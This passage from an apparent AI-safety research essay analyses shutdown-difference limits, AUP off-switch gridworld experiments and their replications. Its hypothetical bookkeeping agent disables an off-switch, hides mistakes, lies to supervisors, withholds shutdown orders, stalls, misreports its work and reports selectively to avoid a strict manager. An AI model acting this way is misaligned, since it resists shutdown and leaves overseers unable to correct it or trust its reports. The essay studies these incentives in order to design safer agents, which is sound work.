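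The shutdown difference alone can't settle the dispute, because it measures only how much an action changes the chance of shutdown, regardless of how the action does so. Suppose the bookkeeping agent discovers that it has been paying clients' money into the wrong accounts. Telling the managers might raise the chance of shutdown by 0.4, and so might wrecking the firm's records. An absolute limit forbids both actions, while a one-sided limit permits both. The one-sided limit is probably better for an agent that may have to report its own faults, if another rule of at least equal priority forbids the sabotage. Without such a rule, the case for an absolute limit is much stronger.

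## The off-switch gridworld experiment

"Correction", a small simulated level in *Conservative Agency* by Turner and colleagues, appears to be the most direct test so far of a no-op comparison in which doing nothing leads to shutdown. This early result, from 2019, used toy agents that move around a grid. Whether the agents left their off-switch alone depended on two of the choices from the previous section: how far ahead the comparison extends, and whether it counts changes in both directions.

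### Attainable utility preservation

The agents use attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method for limiting side effects. It is based on the assumption that designers will often get an agent's reward slightly wrong and want to correct it later. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment before then, the correction comes too late. Broken equipment makes many goals harder to reach, probably including the one the designers should have given the robot. AUP therefore penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, even ones nobody wants it to pursue.

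The calculation has four steps:

1. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals. In the experiment they are random, and each assigns every state of the grid a score between 0 and 1.
2. For each auxiliary goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(a), the total score it could collect if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Later steps count for slightly less than earlier ones. This total is the goal's attainable value.
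3. The agent makes the same estimate for the no-op and adds up the absolute differences: Penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(no-op)|.
4. The agent divides the penalty by a scale, which is the total attainable value after the no-op. It multiplies the result by a strength λ and subtracts it from the ordinary reward R: R_AUP(a) = R(a) − λ × Penalty(a) / Scale.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with attainable values of 10 and 20 if the robot does nothing and 6 and 21 if it spills paint. The penalty for spilling is 4 + 1 = 5 and the scale is 10 + 20 = 30, so with λ at 0.67 the robot loses about 0.11 in reward. The penalty is divided by the scale because the units of a random goal are arbitrary. Multiplying every value by ten makes both the penalty and the scale ten times larger, so the deduction stays the same.

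A penalty based on random goals can deter an agent from avoiding shutdown, even when none of the goals involves the off-switch. An agent that is off can't pursue any goal, so all its attainable values are zero, and avoiding shutdown changes nearly all of them at once. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals were enough to make their agents cautious.

### Two steps to disable the switch

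In "Correction", the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. It can disable the off-switch by touching it. If it doesn't do this within two steps, the episode ends. A yellow indicator appears one step before shutdown and turns red at shutdown. If the agent disables the switch, the episode continues until it reaches the goal or 20 steps have passed.

Disabling the switch is the side effect that the level tests for, and it subtracts 2 points from a score hidden from the agent. An agent that disables the switch and reaches the goal scores 1 − 2 = −1, while an agent that does nothing scores 0.

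One version of AUP is model-free, so it learns from experience instead of planning ahead with a model. It trained for 6,000 episodes, acting at random for the first 4,000 and exploring less after that. The other AUP agents had a perfect model of the level and planned nine steps ahead. By default, there were 30 auxiliary goals, λ was 0.67, and the discount factor was 0.996.

### One no-op against nine

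The earlier example of this switch gave a penalty of 1 for a one-step comparison and 250 for a comparison with actual shutdown. Both figures come from a single auxiliary goal, which scores 1 for every step the agent is on. If the agent disables the switch at once, it can stay on indefinitely, which is worth

1 + 0.996 + 0.996² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250.

If the agent takes one no-op first, it disables the switch on the second step, because attainable value assumes that it then pursues the auxiliary goal as well as it can. Turner and colleagues value this at 0.996 / (1 − 0.996) = 249, which leaves a penalty of 1. Even that may be too high, since the agent is still on during the no-op. That step could arguably count too, which would make the penalty zero.

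An inaction rollout removes the assumption that the idle agent saves itself. The planning agents compare two futures. In one, the agent disables the switch and then does nothing until step nine. In the other, it does nothing from the start, so it is shut off after two steps. The attainable value at the end is 250 in the first future and 0 in the second, and the penalty is 250.

We can estimate what each agent would do with λ at 0.67 and the scale at 249. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, so every attainable value falls to zero and the agent loses another 0.67. Finishing the task is therefore worth 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, before any deduction for the switch.

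| Comparison | Value after disabling | Value after doing nothing | Deduction for disabling | Total for disabling and finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 250 | 249 | 0.003 | 0.33 |
| Nine-step rollout | 250 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.34 |

Doing nothing earns 0, so the agent with the one-step comparison disables the switch and the agent with the rollout doesn't. This simplified calculation is consistent with the experiment. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and with a penalty that strong, AUP agents never finish a task by reaching a goal square in any level.

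The result also depends on the size of the reward. If the goal were worth 2 instead of 1, disabling the switch and finishing would score about 0.66 even with the full rollout, so the agent would do it. Lexical priority avoids this weakness of penalties. Nayebi ranks five layers and gives the working off-switch its own layer, above the general AUP penalty.

A rollout can also be too short. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* points out that Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single moment, so they miss later effects. If shutdown were due at step 12, an agent that had idled for nine steps would still have time to disable the switch, and the two attainable values would be nearly equal again. Turner and colleagues report that rollout length made no difference to their results as long as the rollout covered the relevant events, which in "Correction" happen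 within two steps.

### From power to the chance of shutdown

AUP measures the agent's power, in the sense of how well it could pursue a range of goals, and not the probability of shutdown. Under one condition the two measures agree. Let p be the chance that the agent is off by the end of a rollout, and let V be the attainable value of some goal if the agent is still on. An agent that is off attains nothing, so the expected value at the end is (1 − p)V. If V is the same whether the agent acted or idled, the penalty for that goal is

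|(1 − p_act)V − (1 − p_idle)V| = V × |p_act − p_idle|.

This is V times the size of the shutdown difference, with the rollout length as the horizon. Disabling the switch in "Correction" nearly meets the condition, because it mainly changes whether the agent is on.

In other settings, V changes too. If the bookkeeping agent obtains the password to the firm's bank account, it can do far more than before, so AUP would penalize it heavily. The shutdown difference could still be zero if the managers never found out. Changes in V and p can also cancel out. An agent that gains power while making its own shutdown more likely may have the same expected attainable value as an idle one, so its penalty may be near zero.

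The results therefore don't show how well a limit on the shutdown difference would work in general. The lesson about looking ahead does apply more widely, because any measure that lets the imagined idle agent save itself from shutdown will underestimate the effect of disabling a switch. Anyone designing such a limit also has to decide which direction of change counts.

### Which variants left the switch alone

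Turner and colleagues changed one part of AUP at a time. They also tested a standard learner with no penalty and an agent that used relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for losing access to states it could have reached if it had been idle from the start.

| Agent | How it differs from full AUP | Left the switch alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | – | Yes |
| Inaction AUP | Imagines an agent that has been idle since the start, not just from the current step | Yes |
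| Model-free AUP | Looks only one step ahead | No |
| Starting-state AUP | Compares with the state at the start | No |
| Decrease AUP | Counts only losses of attainable value | No |
| Relative reachability | Counts only losses of reachable states | No |
| Standard | Has no penalty | No |

Decrease AUP fails even with a perfect model and a full rollout. It penalizes only losses in attainable value, and disabling the switch raises that value from 0 to 250, so the penalty is zero. Relative reachability fails for the same reason, since an agent that stays on can reach more states than one that is off.

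Turner and colleagues argue that penalizing only losses of power isn't enough, because people also have to remain able to correct the agent. Such a penalty seems natural for side effects, where the worry is that the agent will break something, but an agent that expects to be off if it idles could hide somewhere in the factory without being penalized. In terms of the shutdown difference, a measure that counts only losses of power detects actions that make shutdown more likely and misses those that make it less likely. A one-sided limit that bans only resistance does the reverse, so it would have caught the disabled switch. The failure of Decrease AUP therefore doesn't show that a limit on the shutdown difference has to be absolute.

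According to Turner and colleagues, starting-state AUP fails for the same reason as the model-free version. At the start, the agent is on and still has time to disable the switch, so its attainable values already reflect its ability to stay on. Disabling the switch keeps those values about the same.

Full AUP was the only version to get the best outcome on all five levels in the study. Inaction AUP failed on another level, where it rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put it back on the belt.

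### Replications and later tests

The level first appeared in 2018, as "Survival Incentive", in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which first proposed AUP. The version that compared only one step had the same problem in that paper. Researchers at DeepMind then built their own implementation for *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* and tested eight versions of a side-effect penalty with each of two baselines.

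When the baseline was an agent that had been idle from the start, the three versions that counted only losses of reachable states or attainable value disabled the switch. The three matching versions that counted absolute changes, meaning gains as well as losses, left it alone. This is good evidence that the direction of change matters, since the researchers tried eight penalty strengths for each version, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the best. The successes are a little less impressive because the researchers chose the best strength using the hidden measure of performance, which a designer wouldn't normally have. The result also supports half of a prediction by Turner and colleagues, who expected relative reachability to pass all their levels if it counted absolute changes and restarted its baseline at every step.

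The two studies got different results when they used the starting state as the baseline. All eight versions of DeepMind's agent left the switch alone, while Turner's agent disabled it. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the DeepMind work, notes this as the one exception to otherwise similar results. The DeepMind researchers suggest that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it can't be undone. It may also matter that shutdown ends the episode, and with it any further penalties.

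DeepMind has no results for a baseline that restarts at every step, because its method for computing rollouts assumed a deterministic environment and the level wasn't deterministic. So the replication compares losses with absolute changes, but not one no-op with a full rollout. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) repeats the AUP results and extends the method to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, but describes the work as a way to reduce an agent's impact, not as a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

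*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes another off-switch level, from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, in which one tile has a 50% chance of freezing the agent and a button disables the tile. The DeepMind researchers note that the contrast between losses and absolute changes doesn't hold there, because the episode continues after the agent gets stuck. A stuck agent can presumably still collect its square's score, so shutdown no longer reduces every attainable value to zero. The result in "Correction" therefore depends partly on how the designer represents shutdown.

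Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave a text version of this second level to four language models from 2025, without any no-op comparison. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, earned a nearly perfect hidden score for not resisting interruption. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that the object "must have been picked up". An agent can therefore score well on an off-switch level without knowing that there is an off-switch.

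In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt AUP's comparison with a cautious default action to language-model agents, but they test it on coding tasks and text games, not on shutdown.

### When the best result is an unfinished task

In "Correction", the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch. Turner and colleagues say this and count "no side effect, incomplete" as the best outcome, so a program that never does anything would get a perfect result.

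Full AUP isn't such a program, since it finished its tasks on the other levels while avoiding their side effects, but it didn't face shutdown on those levels. No level in the experiment combines a task that the agent can do honestly with a shutdown that it can avoid. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can stop an agent from disabling an off-switch, but not whether the same penalty would let the agent do honest work that happened to keep it running.

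The level also has no overseers who watch the agent, judge its work or change their minds. A timer shuts the agent down after two steps, with probability 1 if the agent leaves the switch alone and 0 if it doesn't. *Towards a New Impact Measure* presents it as an advantage that its theorem about accepting shutdown applies to anything that might disable the agent, not just off-switches. But this breadth means that AUP penalizes a robot for stepping out of the way of a falling crate as well as for hiding from its overseers, since both change its attainable values by the same amount. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* likewise warns that penalizing gains as well as losses can hinder desirable changes.

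The 2018 proposal predicts that AUP agents will "take great care not to change the likelihood we shut them down", and that this will discourage them from doing things people disapprove of. But as the reader who objected to Thornley's theorem pointed out, doing good work also changes that likelihood. A level that tests the prediction would need at least one honest action that keeps the agent on.

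## Ordinary work when an idle agent would be shut down or left running

Managers keep a bookkeeping agent because it enters invoices, and they get rid of one that doesn't. This makes a no-op baseline hard to apply to ordinary work. The objection has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Overseers respond to what an agent does.
2. They also respond to its doing nothing.
3. Honest work therefore changes the chance of shutdown, compared with the no-op.
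4. A limit on the shutdown difference therefore treats honest work as interference.

The first premise isn't true of every off-switch. If a firm turns off all its programs at six on Fridays, honest work doesn't change the chance of shutdown, and the limit forbids only tampering with the schedule. The timer in "Correction" was a switch of this kind. But people usually want an off-switch so that they can use it when something goes wrong, and overseers are useful only if they are more likely to press it after a disaster than after good work.

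People would usually shut down an idle agent, because it costs money while its work piles up. The exceptions are agents that people expect to wait, such as a program that answers the phone at night, which is doing its job even when nobody calls.

The third step doesn't strictly follow from the first two. Managers might switch off an idle agent because it is useless and a working agent because it makes mistakes, and the chances of shutdown might happen to be equal. A tolerance makes this coincidence more likely because the chances only have to be close, but nothing about honest work keeps them close.

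The fourth step depends on what "interference" means. The subtraction is correct, since good work does make shutdown less likely in many jobs. The reader who objected to Thornley's theorem thought that a competent agent's work always makes shutdown less likely, and that people in a sense want an agent that reduces the chance to zero. "Always" is too strong, since a competent agent may also report its mistakes or finish its job, and either can lead to shutdown. But the objection requires only that some good work changes the chance of shutdown by more than the tolerance, in either direction.

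### When idleness brings shutdown

Suppose one time step is a month, and the managers decide at the end of it whether to keep the agent. The figures are invented, and the tolerance is 0.1 in both directions.

| What the agent does | Chance of shutdown | Shutdown difference | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0 | Yes |
| Enters the invoices well | 0.10 | −0.50 | No |
| Enters no invoices, but misleads a supervisor | 0.55 | −0.05 | Yes |

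By this measure, honest work interferes with shutdown ten times as much as lying to a supervisor, so the rule forbids the work and permits the lie. In 100 such months, the work prevents about 50 shutdowns and the lie about 5. The managers keep the agent in the first case because they can see that the invoices are done, and in the second because they believe something false. The shutdown difference depends only on how many shutdowns are prevented, not on why the managers keep the agent.

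The tolerance also favors bad work over good work. The agent can do anything that keeps the chance of shutdown between 0.50 and 0.70. It can enter so few invoices that the managers shut it down about half the time, but it is not allowed to do the job well, because that would lower the chance below 0.50.

Some systems shut down idle programs automatically. An idle timeout stops a program after a set period without activity. For example, the administrator of a Jupyter server, which runs code for interactive notebooks, can set it to shut down the process behind a notebook after a given number of idle seconds. By default, the server leaves busy processes running. A watchdog timer protects against programs that have crashed or frozen. On Linux, a program that opens the watchdog device has to write to it at regular intervals, and if the program misses a deadline, the machine restarts.

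These mechanisms can produce the largest possible shutdown difference. Suppose a server has a 30-minute timeout and the agent has been idle for 29 minutes. Five minutes from now, the agent will be off if it does nothing, but still on if it adds up a column of figures. With a five-minute horizon, the sum therefore has a shutdown difference of −1, the same as disabling the off-switch in "Correction". With a one-day horizon, the difference is zero, because the agent is idle again after the sum in an inaction rollout, so the timeout shuts it down in both cases.

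Whether an idle agent is shut down also depends on how the no-op is defined. A notebook may time out if the agent ends its turn, but not if the agent runs a ten-minute pause command, which keeps the notebook's process busy. A watchdog will restart the machine during a long enough off step if the agent sends the regular signals itself, but not if a separate program does. It is also unclear whether a restart counts as a shutdown, since the agent may carry on where it stopped.

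A designer could avoid some of this by counting only people's decisions to switch the agent off, not automatic shutdowns. But people sometimes set a timeout as a safeguard, to keep an unwatched agent from running all weekend. If automatic shutdowns didn't count, disabling that timeout would score zero.

Raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.5 would permit the honest month, but it would also permit anything else that leaves the chance of shutdown at 0.10 or above. Suppose the agent enters the invoices carelessly, which gives a 0.40 chance that the managers find out and switch it off. It then deletes the error log, and the chance falls to 0.15. That is 0.45 lower than if it had idled, so the rule permits the deletion. No tolerance can permit the honest month and forbid the deletion, because the honest month reduces the chance of shutdown even more, relative to idling.

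A one-sided rule doesn't help either. If the rule forbids only lowering the chance of shutdown, it forbids ordinary work whenever an idle agent would be shut down, since working lowers that chance. A rule that forbids only raising the chance permits the work but also lets the agent cut the wires to its off-switch.

Judging the work one day at a time looks more promising. If the managers respond to each day separately, the 0.60 chance of shutdown over 30 days of idling is about 3% a day, and the 0.10 chance over 30 days of work is about 0.35% a day. If the agent works today and then idles for 29 days, as an inaction rollout assumes, its chance of shutdown over the 30 days is about 0.589 instead of 0.60, a difference of −0.011. A limit of 0.1 on each action therefore permits each day's work. But like the limit that let through twenty flattering emails, it also permits interference that is spread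 over many small actions. Limiting the running total to 0.1 instead would stop the agent's honest work after nine days.

The overseers could instead change the baseline by promising to leave idle agents running. This may be less of a burden than it seems, because the baseline depends on what they would do with an idle agent, and they will seldom have to keep the promise if the agent normally works. If the probabilities are the agent's own, the agent must believe the promise for it to change the baseline. The promise would also prevent overseers from shutting down an agent that has stopped working because of a fault, which is the kind of problem engineers install watchdog timers to catch.

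Suppose the agent believes the promise, and the chance of shutdown under the no-op falls from 0.60 to 0.02. Honest work now has a shutdown difference of 0.10 − 0.02 = +0.08, which the rule permits. In this example, the promise helps honest work more than a one-sided rule does, without loosening the tolerance. But if the managers become only slightly less satisfied and the chance of shutdown for a working agent rises above 0.12, the rule forbids the work again, this time because it makes shutdown too likely.

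The managers could promise to switch off idle agents exactly as often as agents that work well, so that good work would score zero. But they would have to know that rate for every job in advance, and the baseline would in effect be good work labeled "no-op".

### When idleness averts shutdown

In some jobs, people leave an idle agent running without having promised to, perhaps because it is cheap to run or because nobody has noticed that it has stopped working. A working agent can make mistakes that people see. Suppose the chances are as follows, with the tolerance still at 0.1 in both directions.

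| What the agent does | Chance of shutdown | Shutdown difference | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0 | Yes |
| Works and leaves its mistakes visible | 0.15 | +0.13 | No |
| Works and hides its mistakes | 0.02 | 0 | Yes |

The agent may idle or work secretively, but it may not work openly. Under lexical priority, it chooses the permitted option that better serves the task, which is secretive work because that gets the invoices entered. The rule therefore leads the agent to hide its mistakes. The reader who objected to Thornley's theorem similarly argued that an agent required to keep the chance of shutdown constant will prefer that people not know which events it caused.

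Concealment scores zero because it averts a shutdown that an idle agent, which makes no mistakes, would never face. Hiding mistakes lowers the chance of shutdown by 0.13 compared with working openly. This is the comparison most managers would care about, but the no-op baseline measures only the difference from an idle agent.

There is something to be said for the limit here, since it also gives the agent a reason to make fewer mistakes. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in 20% of months, and managers who learn of one switch it off with a chance of 0.67. In other months the chance is 0.02. The overall chance under open work is then

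0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.15.

If the agent reduced the share of months in which it made serious mistakes to 15%, the overall chance would be just under 0.12, and the rule would permit open work.

However, care doesn't help once the agent has made a mistake. The chance of shutdown is 0.02 if it keeps quiet and 0.67 if it confesses. Confessing has a shutdown difference of +0.65, so a limit on each action's shutdown difference forbids it. A worse mistake will usually make the difference larger, so the limit is most likely to forbid the reports that managers most need.

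A looser tolerance would have to be at least 0.13 to permit open work and at least 0.65 to permit the confession. A tolerance of 0.65 would also permit a lot of resistance in other situations. In the invoice example with a 0.60 chance of shutdown under the no-op, the agent could even disable its off-switch.

A one-sided rule does better because it permits open work and confessions at any tolerance. But it also permits concealment, which still scores zero, so the agent's choice depends on what it wants. Suppose staying on to do more work is worth 10 to the agent and being off is worth nothing. Open work is then worth 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 and secretive work is worth 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so the agent still hides its mistakes. The one-sided rule never forbids honesty, but the designer needs a separate rule to require it.

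An agent can avoid shutdown by hiding something even when it isn't thinking about shutdown. For instance, it might conceal an error to keep a client and so happen to keep its managers content. A commenter on Thornley's proposed solution to the shutdown problem thought it natural for agents to avoid shutdown as a side effect of tricking people, manipulating them or hiding things from them. The commenter doubted that "incidental" was a good description of this kind of manipulation of the shutdown button. A measure based on intentions might miss such cases. The shutdown difference can in principle detect them, but only if the baseline includes the chance of shutdown that the concealment removes.

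The overall chance of shutdown has another limitation, which a different baseline wouldn't remove. If the designer replaced the no-op with open work, the baseline would be 0.15. An agent could then hide all its mistakes, arrange for a random number generator to switch it off in 15% of months, and still have a shutdown difference of zero.

| What the agent does | Shutdown after a serious mistake | Shutdown after a good month | Overall chance |
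|---|---|---|---|
| Works openly | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Hides its mistakes | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Hides its mistakes, with random shutdowns | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* tentatively suggests that causation is the key to cases like this one. The agent should not cause any switch between outcomes where the button is pressed and outcomes where it isn't, even if the frequency of each stays the same. A commenter asked why such switches would be bad if the probability of a press didn't change. The reply was that the button is there to let people choose. If the agent presses it when they don't want it pressed, and blocks it equally often when they do, it goes against their wishes in both cases, even though the probability of a press stays the same.

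Thornley's objector made much the same point with a hidden button. Suppose an agent hides the button and later notices that everyone is unhappy but nobody can reach the button. Nobody would want the agent to restore the original probability of a press, and people would probably want it to press the button for certain. On this view, it matters that bad outcomes still lead to shutdown, and a single overall probability doesn't show whether they do. The table's first two columns come closer, but someone has to decide what counts as a serious mistake before filling them in.

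An agent may also be shut down because it has succeeded. Suppose the managers bought the agent to clear a backlog of 500 invoices and will have no use for it afterwards. If it does nothing this week, they assume it is still working, and the chance of shutdown is 0.05. If it enters the last invoice, the chance is 0.95. Finishing the job therefore has a shutdown difference of +0.90, and an absolute limit forbids it.

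A one-sided rule solves this problem if the agent wants to finish the backlog and has no further aim that requires it to stay on. Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking design relies on finished work leading to shutdown, so an absolute limit would forbid such an agent from completing its tasks. A promise to leave agents on after they finish would bring the difference back towards zero, but the firm would then pay to run programs it doesn't need just to satisfy the measure.

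### When silence keeps the agent running

In the third case, the agent's own inaction prevents a shutdown that people want. Suppose one of the managers is travelling and writes to the firm's inbox, asking the office to switch the agent off. Only the agent reads the inbox. The chance of shutdown tonight is 0.02 if the agent does nothing and 0.95 if it passes the message on.

Passing on the order has a shutdown difference of +0.93, so an absolute limit forbids it, while staying silent has a difference of zero and is allowed. The rule against interfering with shutdown therefore requires the agent to withhold a shutdown order from the people who could carry it out.

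A broken switch produces a similar result. Suppose the managers have a 0.30 chance of pressing the off-switch this month, but a wire has come loose and only the agent knows. If the agent says nothing, the chance of shutdown is zero. If it reports the fault, the managers will repair the switch and the chance is 0.30. The report therefore has a shutdown difference of +0.30, which is over the limit. If the designer counts presses instead of shutdowns, both options give 0.30 and are permitted, but the agent still has no duty to report the fault.

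The rule does forbid the agent from pulling out the wire itself. When the switch works, the chance of shutdown under the no-op is 0.30, and pulling out the wire reduces it to zero, a difference of −0.30. The managers end up with a switch that doesn't work in both situations, but the agent breaks the rule only if it pulls out the wire.

Better measurement can't rule out harmful silence, because the no-op differs from itself by zero for any horizon and any forecast of what the overseers will do. A looser tolerance or a one-sided rule can permit the agent to speak up but can't require it to, since both always permit the no-op. A designer who wants to forbid harmful silence has to give up the guarantee that the no-op is always permitted.

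Someone defending the baseline could say that silence isn't interference, and that a ban on interfering was never meant to create a duty to help. That is reasonable if the agent merely happens to know something useful. It is less convincing if the managers gave the agent the inbox and rely on it to pass on their messages. Before that, a clerk would have read the shutdown order and delivered it. The agent's silence prevents a shutdown that the clerk would have helped bring about, but the baseline misses this effect because its comparison starts after the agent has replaced the clerk.

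Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, notes that corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues understood it, requires an agent to repair safety measures as well as accept shutdown. On this view, a designer could add a second rule that requires the agent to relay stop orders and report broken switches. This seems right, but the second rule has to rank above an absolute limit on the shutdown difference, or the limit will forbid what the second rule requires. A one-sided limit doesn't conflict with the second rule in these examples.

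In Benavoli and colleagues' version, inaction means keeping the switch in the position a person has asked for. This version might work for the message in the inbox, because the manager has said "off" and leaving the agent on would count as disobedience. It doesn't work for the loose wire, because nobody has asked for anything yet.

Promising to leave idle agents running doesn't help here, because the agent already stays on by doing nothing. The managers would do better to rely less on the agent. They could send stop orders by a second route, test the switch every week, or wire it so that a broken connection cuts the power. A loose wire would then turn the agent off even if the agent said nothing. None of these precautions requires a comparison with the no-op.

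### Satisfying people and manipulating them

In the first case, the agent could reduce the chance of shutdown by entering the invoices or by lying to a supervisor. The shutdown difference doesn't distinguish between these, but Thornley does. In Thornley's view, an agent that avoids early shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting shutdown, but an agent that avoids it by satisfying its user isn't. The word "early" excludes cases where people switch off an agent because its job is done.

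Thornley thinks it may be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown, partly because whether an action counts as resisting depends in part on people's preferences, which are complicated. Simple conditions are easier to instil, and a limit on the shutdown difference is simple because it leaves out people's preferences about how an agent may influence them. Without those preferences, it can't distinguish good service from manipulation.

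Even people who know all the facts may be unable to tell whether an AI is doing ordinary work or influencing its own shutdown. A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagined an AI whose goal is to make money for its user. It influences the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI, including the user. The AI may be doing its job, since the user now has more money, but it may also be bribing the user not to press the shutdown button. The commenter could not see how anyone would tell, and began to doubt that the shutdown problem made sense.

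One suspicious feature of the stipend is that it depends on keeping the AI on. Suppose it is worth $100 a month. A user who shuts the AI down after one month gives up $1,100 over the rest of the year. If the AI had instead persuaded the government to pay the same $1,200 as a single grant, the user could switch the AI off without losing any of it. The stipend therefore looks more like a bribe than the grant does, and the grant looks more like earnings.

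This test isn't reliable, because ordinary work also gives people a reason to keep an agent running. If the managers switch off the bookkeeping agent, they lose next month's bookkeeping. An employee's usefulness puts the same sort of pressure on an employer, and people don't usually consider it bribery. The stipend seems worse mainly because the AI brought about a new payment for running AIs, when it could have sought money that didn't depend on running them. But if the government had good reasons of its own to subsidise such systems, it would be less clear that the stipend is worse.

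The shutdown difference doesn't distinguish the stipend from honest trading. Suppose an idle AI has a 0.60 chance of shutdown, and either the stipend or an equal income from honest trading lowers it to 0.05. The difference is −0.55 in both cases, so any tolerance or one-sided rule that permits one also permits the other. Thornley's restriction to states where an agent can influence only the chance of shutdown avoids the comparison, because making money for the user is another effect, but it also leaves the stipend unjudged.

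Another commenter proposed looking at the AI's reasoning. If researchers could read its internal workings well enough, they could see whether it had considered that the stipend would make shutdown less likely, and whether it treated this as an advantage, a drawback or a neutral side effect. The AI would be guilty of something like bribery if it counted the effect as an advantage, but not if it treated it as neutral. This test gives a clear answer in simple cases and, unlike probabilities, can distinguish the stipend from honest trading.

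The first commenter replied that judging an agent's motives is also a deep problem. A revolutionary may sincerely want only to overthrow an unjust hierarchy, and still end up in power. Evolution may have given people habits that tend to win power without their consciously wanting it, and training could presumably do the same to an AI. If training happened to favour systems that people kept running, an AI might learn to prefer schemes like the stipend without considering its off-switch, and researchers inspecting its reasoning would find nothing wrong. Another commenter questioned whether an AI would have a concept that matches "shutdown button". If it didn't, researchers might not know what to look for.

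A more drastic approach is to stop the agent from considering its influence on the button. The forum post *Stop button* describes an AI that evaluates its options on the assumption that nothing it does affects whether people press the button. Such an AI has no reason to manipulate people into leaving it on. But the threat of being switched off also no longer gives it a reason to please them, so if its designers want it to please people, they have to write that into its goals. With this approach, the bookkeeping agent would need a reason to enter the invoices well other than keeping its managers satisfied with it.

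## Incentives to stall, to offset and to act early

An agent under a no-op rule has a small optimization problem to solve. Let V(a) be the value of a plan a for the task, p(a) the chance of shutdown if the agent carries the plan out, p₀ the chance if it does nothing, and ε the tolerance. The agent looks for the plan with the largest V(a) among those for which

|p(a) − p₀| ≤ ε.

In the invoice case, p₀ is 0.60, honest work lowers the chance to 0.10, and the tolerance is 0.1, so the constraint rules out the work. The agent can stall, doing less of the work so that p(a) stays near p₀. It can offset, doing all of the work and adding a second effect that pushes p(a) back up. Or it can act early, lowering p₀ before anyone makes the comparison. An agent that aims only to get the invoices entered has a reason to do any of these, even if it doesn't care about its own survival.

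### Stalling

Doing nothing always satisfies the constraint, and designers usually want this property. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts a baseline that restarts at every step partly because "not acting incurs zero penalty". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses its baseline to constrain behavior, not to judge performance. Under lexical priority, the agent therefore considers how useless the no-op is only when comparing it with other plans that satisfy the constraint. If none of those plans is useful, the agent may as well do nothing.

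An agent can work at many speeds between idling and full effort. Suppose the chance of shutdown falls linearly with the share x of invoices the agent enters, so that p(x) = 0.60 − 0.50x. A tolerance of 0.1 then permits any x up to 0.2, and the agent enters one invoice in five. A tolerance of 0.25 would permit it to enter up to half.

The loss grows over time because managers are more likely to shut down a slow agent. With a 0.50 chance of shutdown each month, the agent lasts two months on average and does a total of 0.4 of a month's work. Without the constraint, it would last ten months on average and do ten months' work, which is 25 times as much. Thorstad calls the performance that designers give up for safety a "safety tax", and argues that they need to know how much agents resist shutdown before they can judge whether the added safety is worth the lost performance.

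How the agent stalls depends on what the managers check. If they check only whether at least half the invoices have been entered, it can enter just under half. If they read only a summary that the agent writes, it can enter every invoice and report having entered only one in five. The agent prefers this second plan because it gets more of the task done than working slowly does. About half the time, the managers then get rid of an agent that they wrongly believe has done too little work.

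In the case where managers would leave an idle agent running, the chance of shutdown is 0.02 if the agent idles and 0.15 if it does all its work openly. If the chance rises in proportion to the amount of open work, the agent can do about 77% of its work openly before the chance passes 0.12. This stall is milder but can last much longer, since the managers have little reason to switch the agent off.

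Lindner and colleagues find a similar incentive in penalties for side effects. Many real environments are so sensitive to small disturbances that the world after any action soon differs in many ways from the world after a no-op. A measure that compares the two worlds in detail penalizes every action heavily, so the agent does best by not acting. If the designer weakens the penalty enough for the agent to act, the penalty may no longer prevent harm, because the measure doesn't distinguish harmful effects from chaotic ones. They think this matters most when the environment is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving around, which an agent needs for almost any task. Sensitivity to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, is much less of a problem.

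The shutdown difference avoids part of this problem because it tracks only one feature of the world. If the agent's work changes the weather but not the chance of shutdown, the change doesn't count. But overseers can be the sensitive part of the environment, and they respond to the agent's most typical action, entering invoices. Suppose a month's work is worth 10, and the designer subtracts a penalty of λ times the size of the shutdown difference. Full work has a difference of 0.5, so it scores 10 − 0.5λ. The agent therefore works full-time if λ is below 20 and does nothing if λ is above 20. Jamming the off-switch has a difference of 0.6, so at λ = 19 the penalty is 0.6 × 19 = 11.4. The agent will jam the switch for any gain above that, which is only slightly more than the value of a month's work.

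Lindner and colleagues add that agents that predict consequences in detail feel the incentive more strongly. The same can happen with the shutdown difference. Suppose ten managers take turns reading the agent's monthly report, and one of them is strict. If the strict manager reads a report, the chance of shutdown is 0.62. In every other case, including when the agent sends nothing, it is 0.02. An agent that doesn't know whose turn it is expects a chance of

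0.1 × 0.62 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.08

if it reports, which is only 0.06 above the idle chance, so it may always report. An agent that knows the rota finds a difference of +0.60 in the strict manager's month and zero in the others. It reports to everyone except the manager most likely to act on what it writes.

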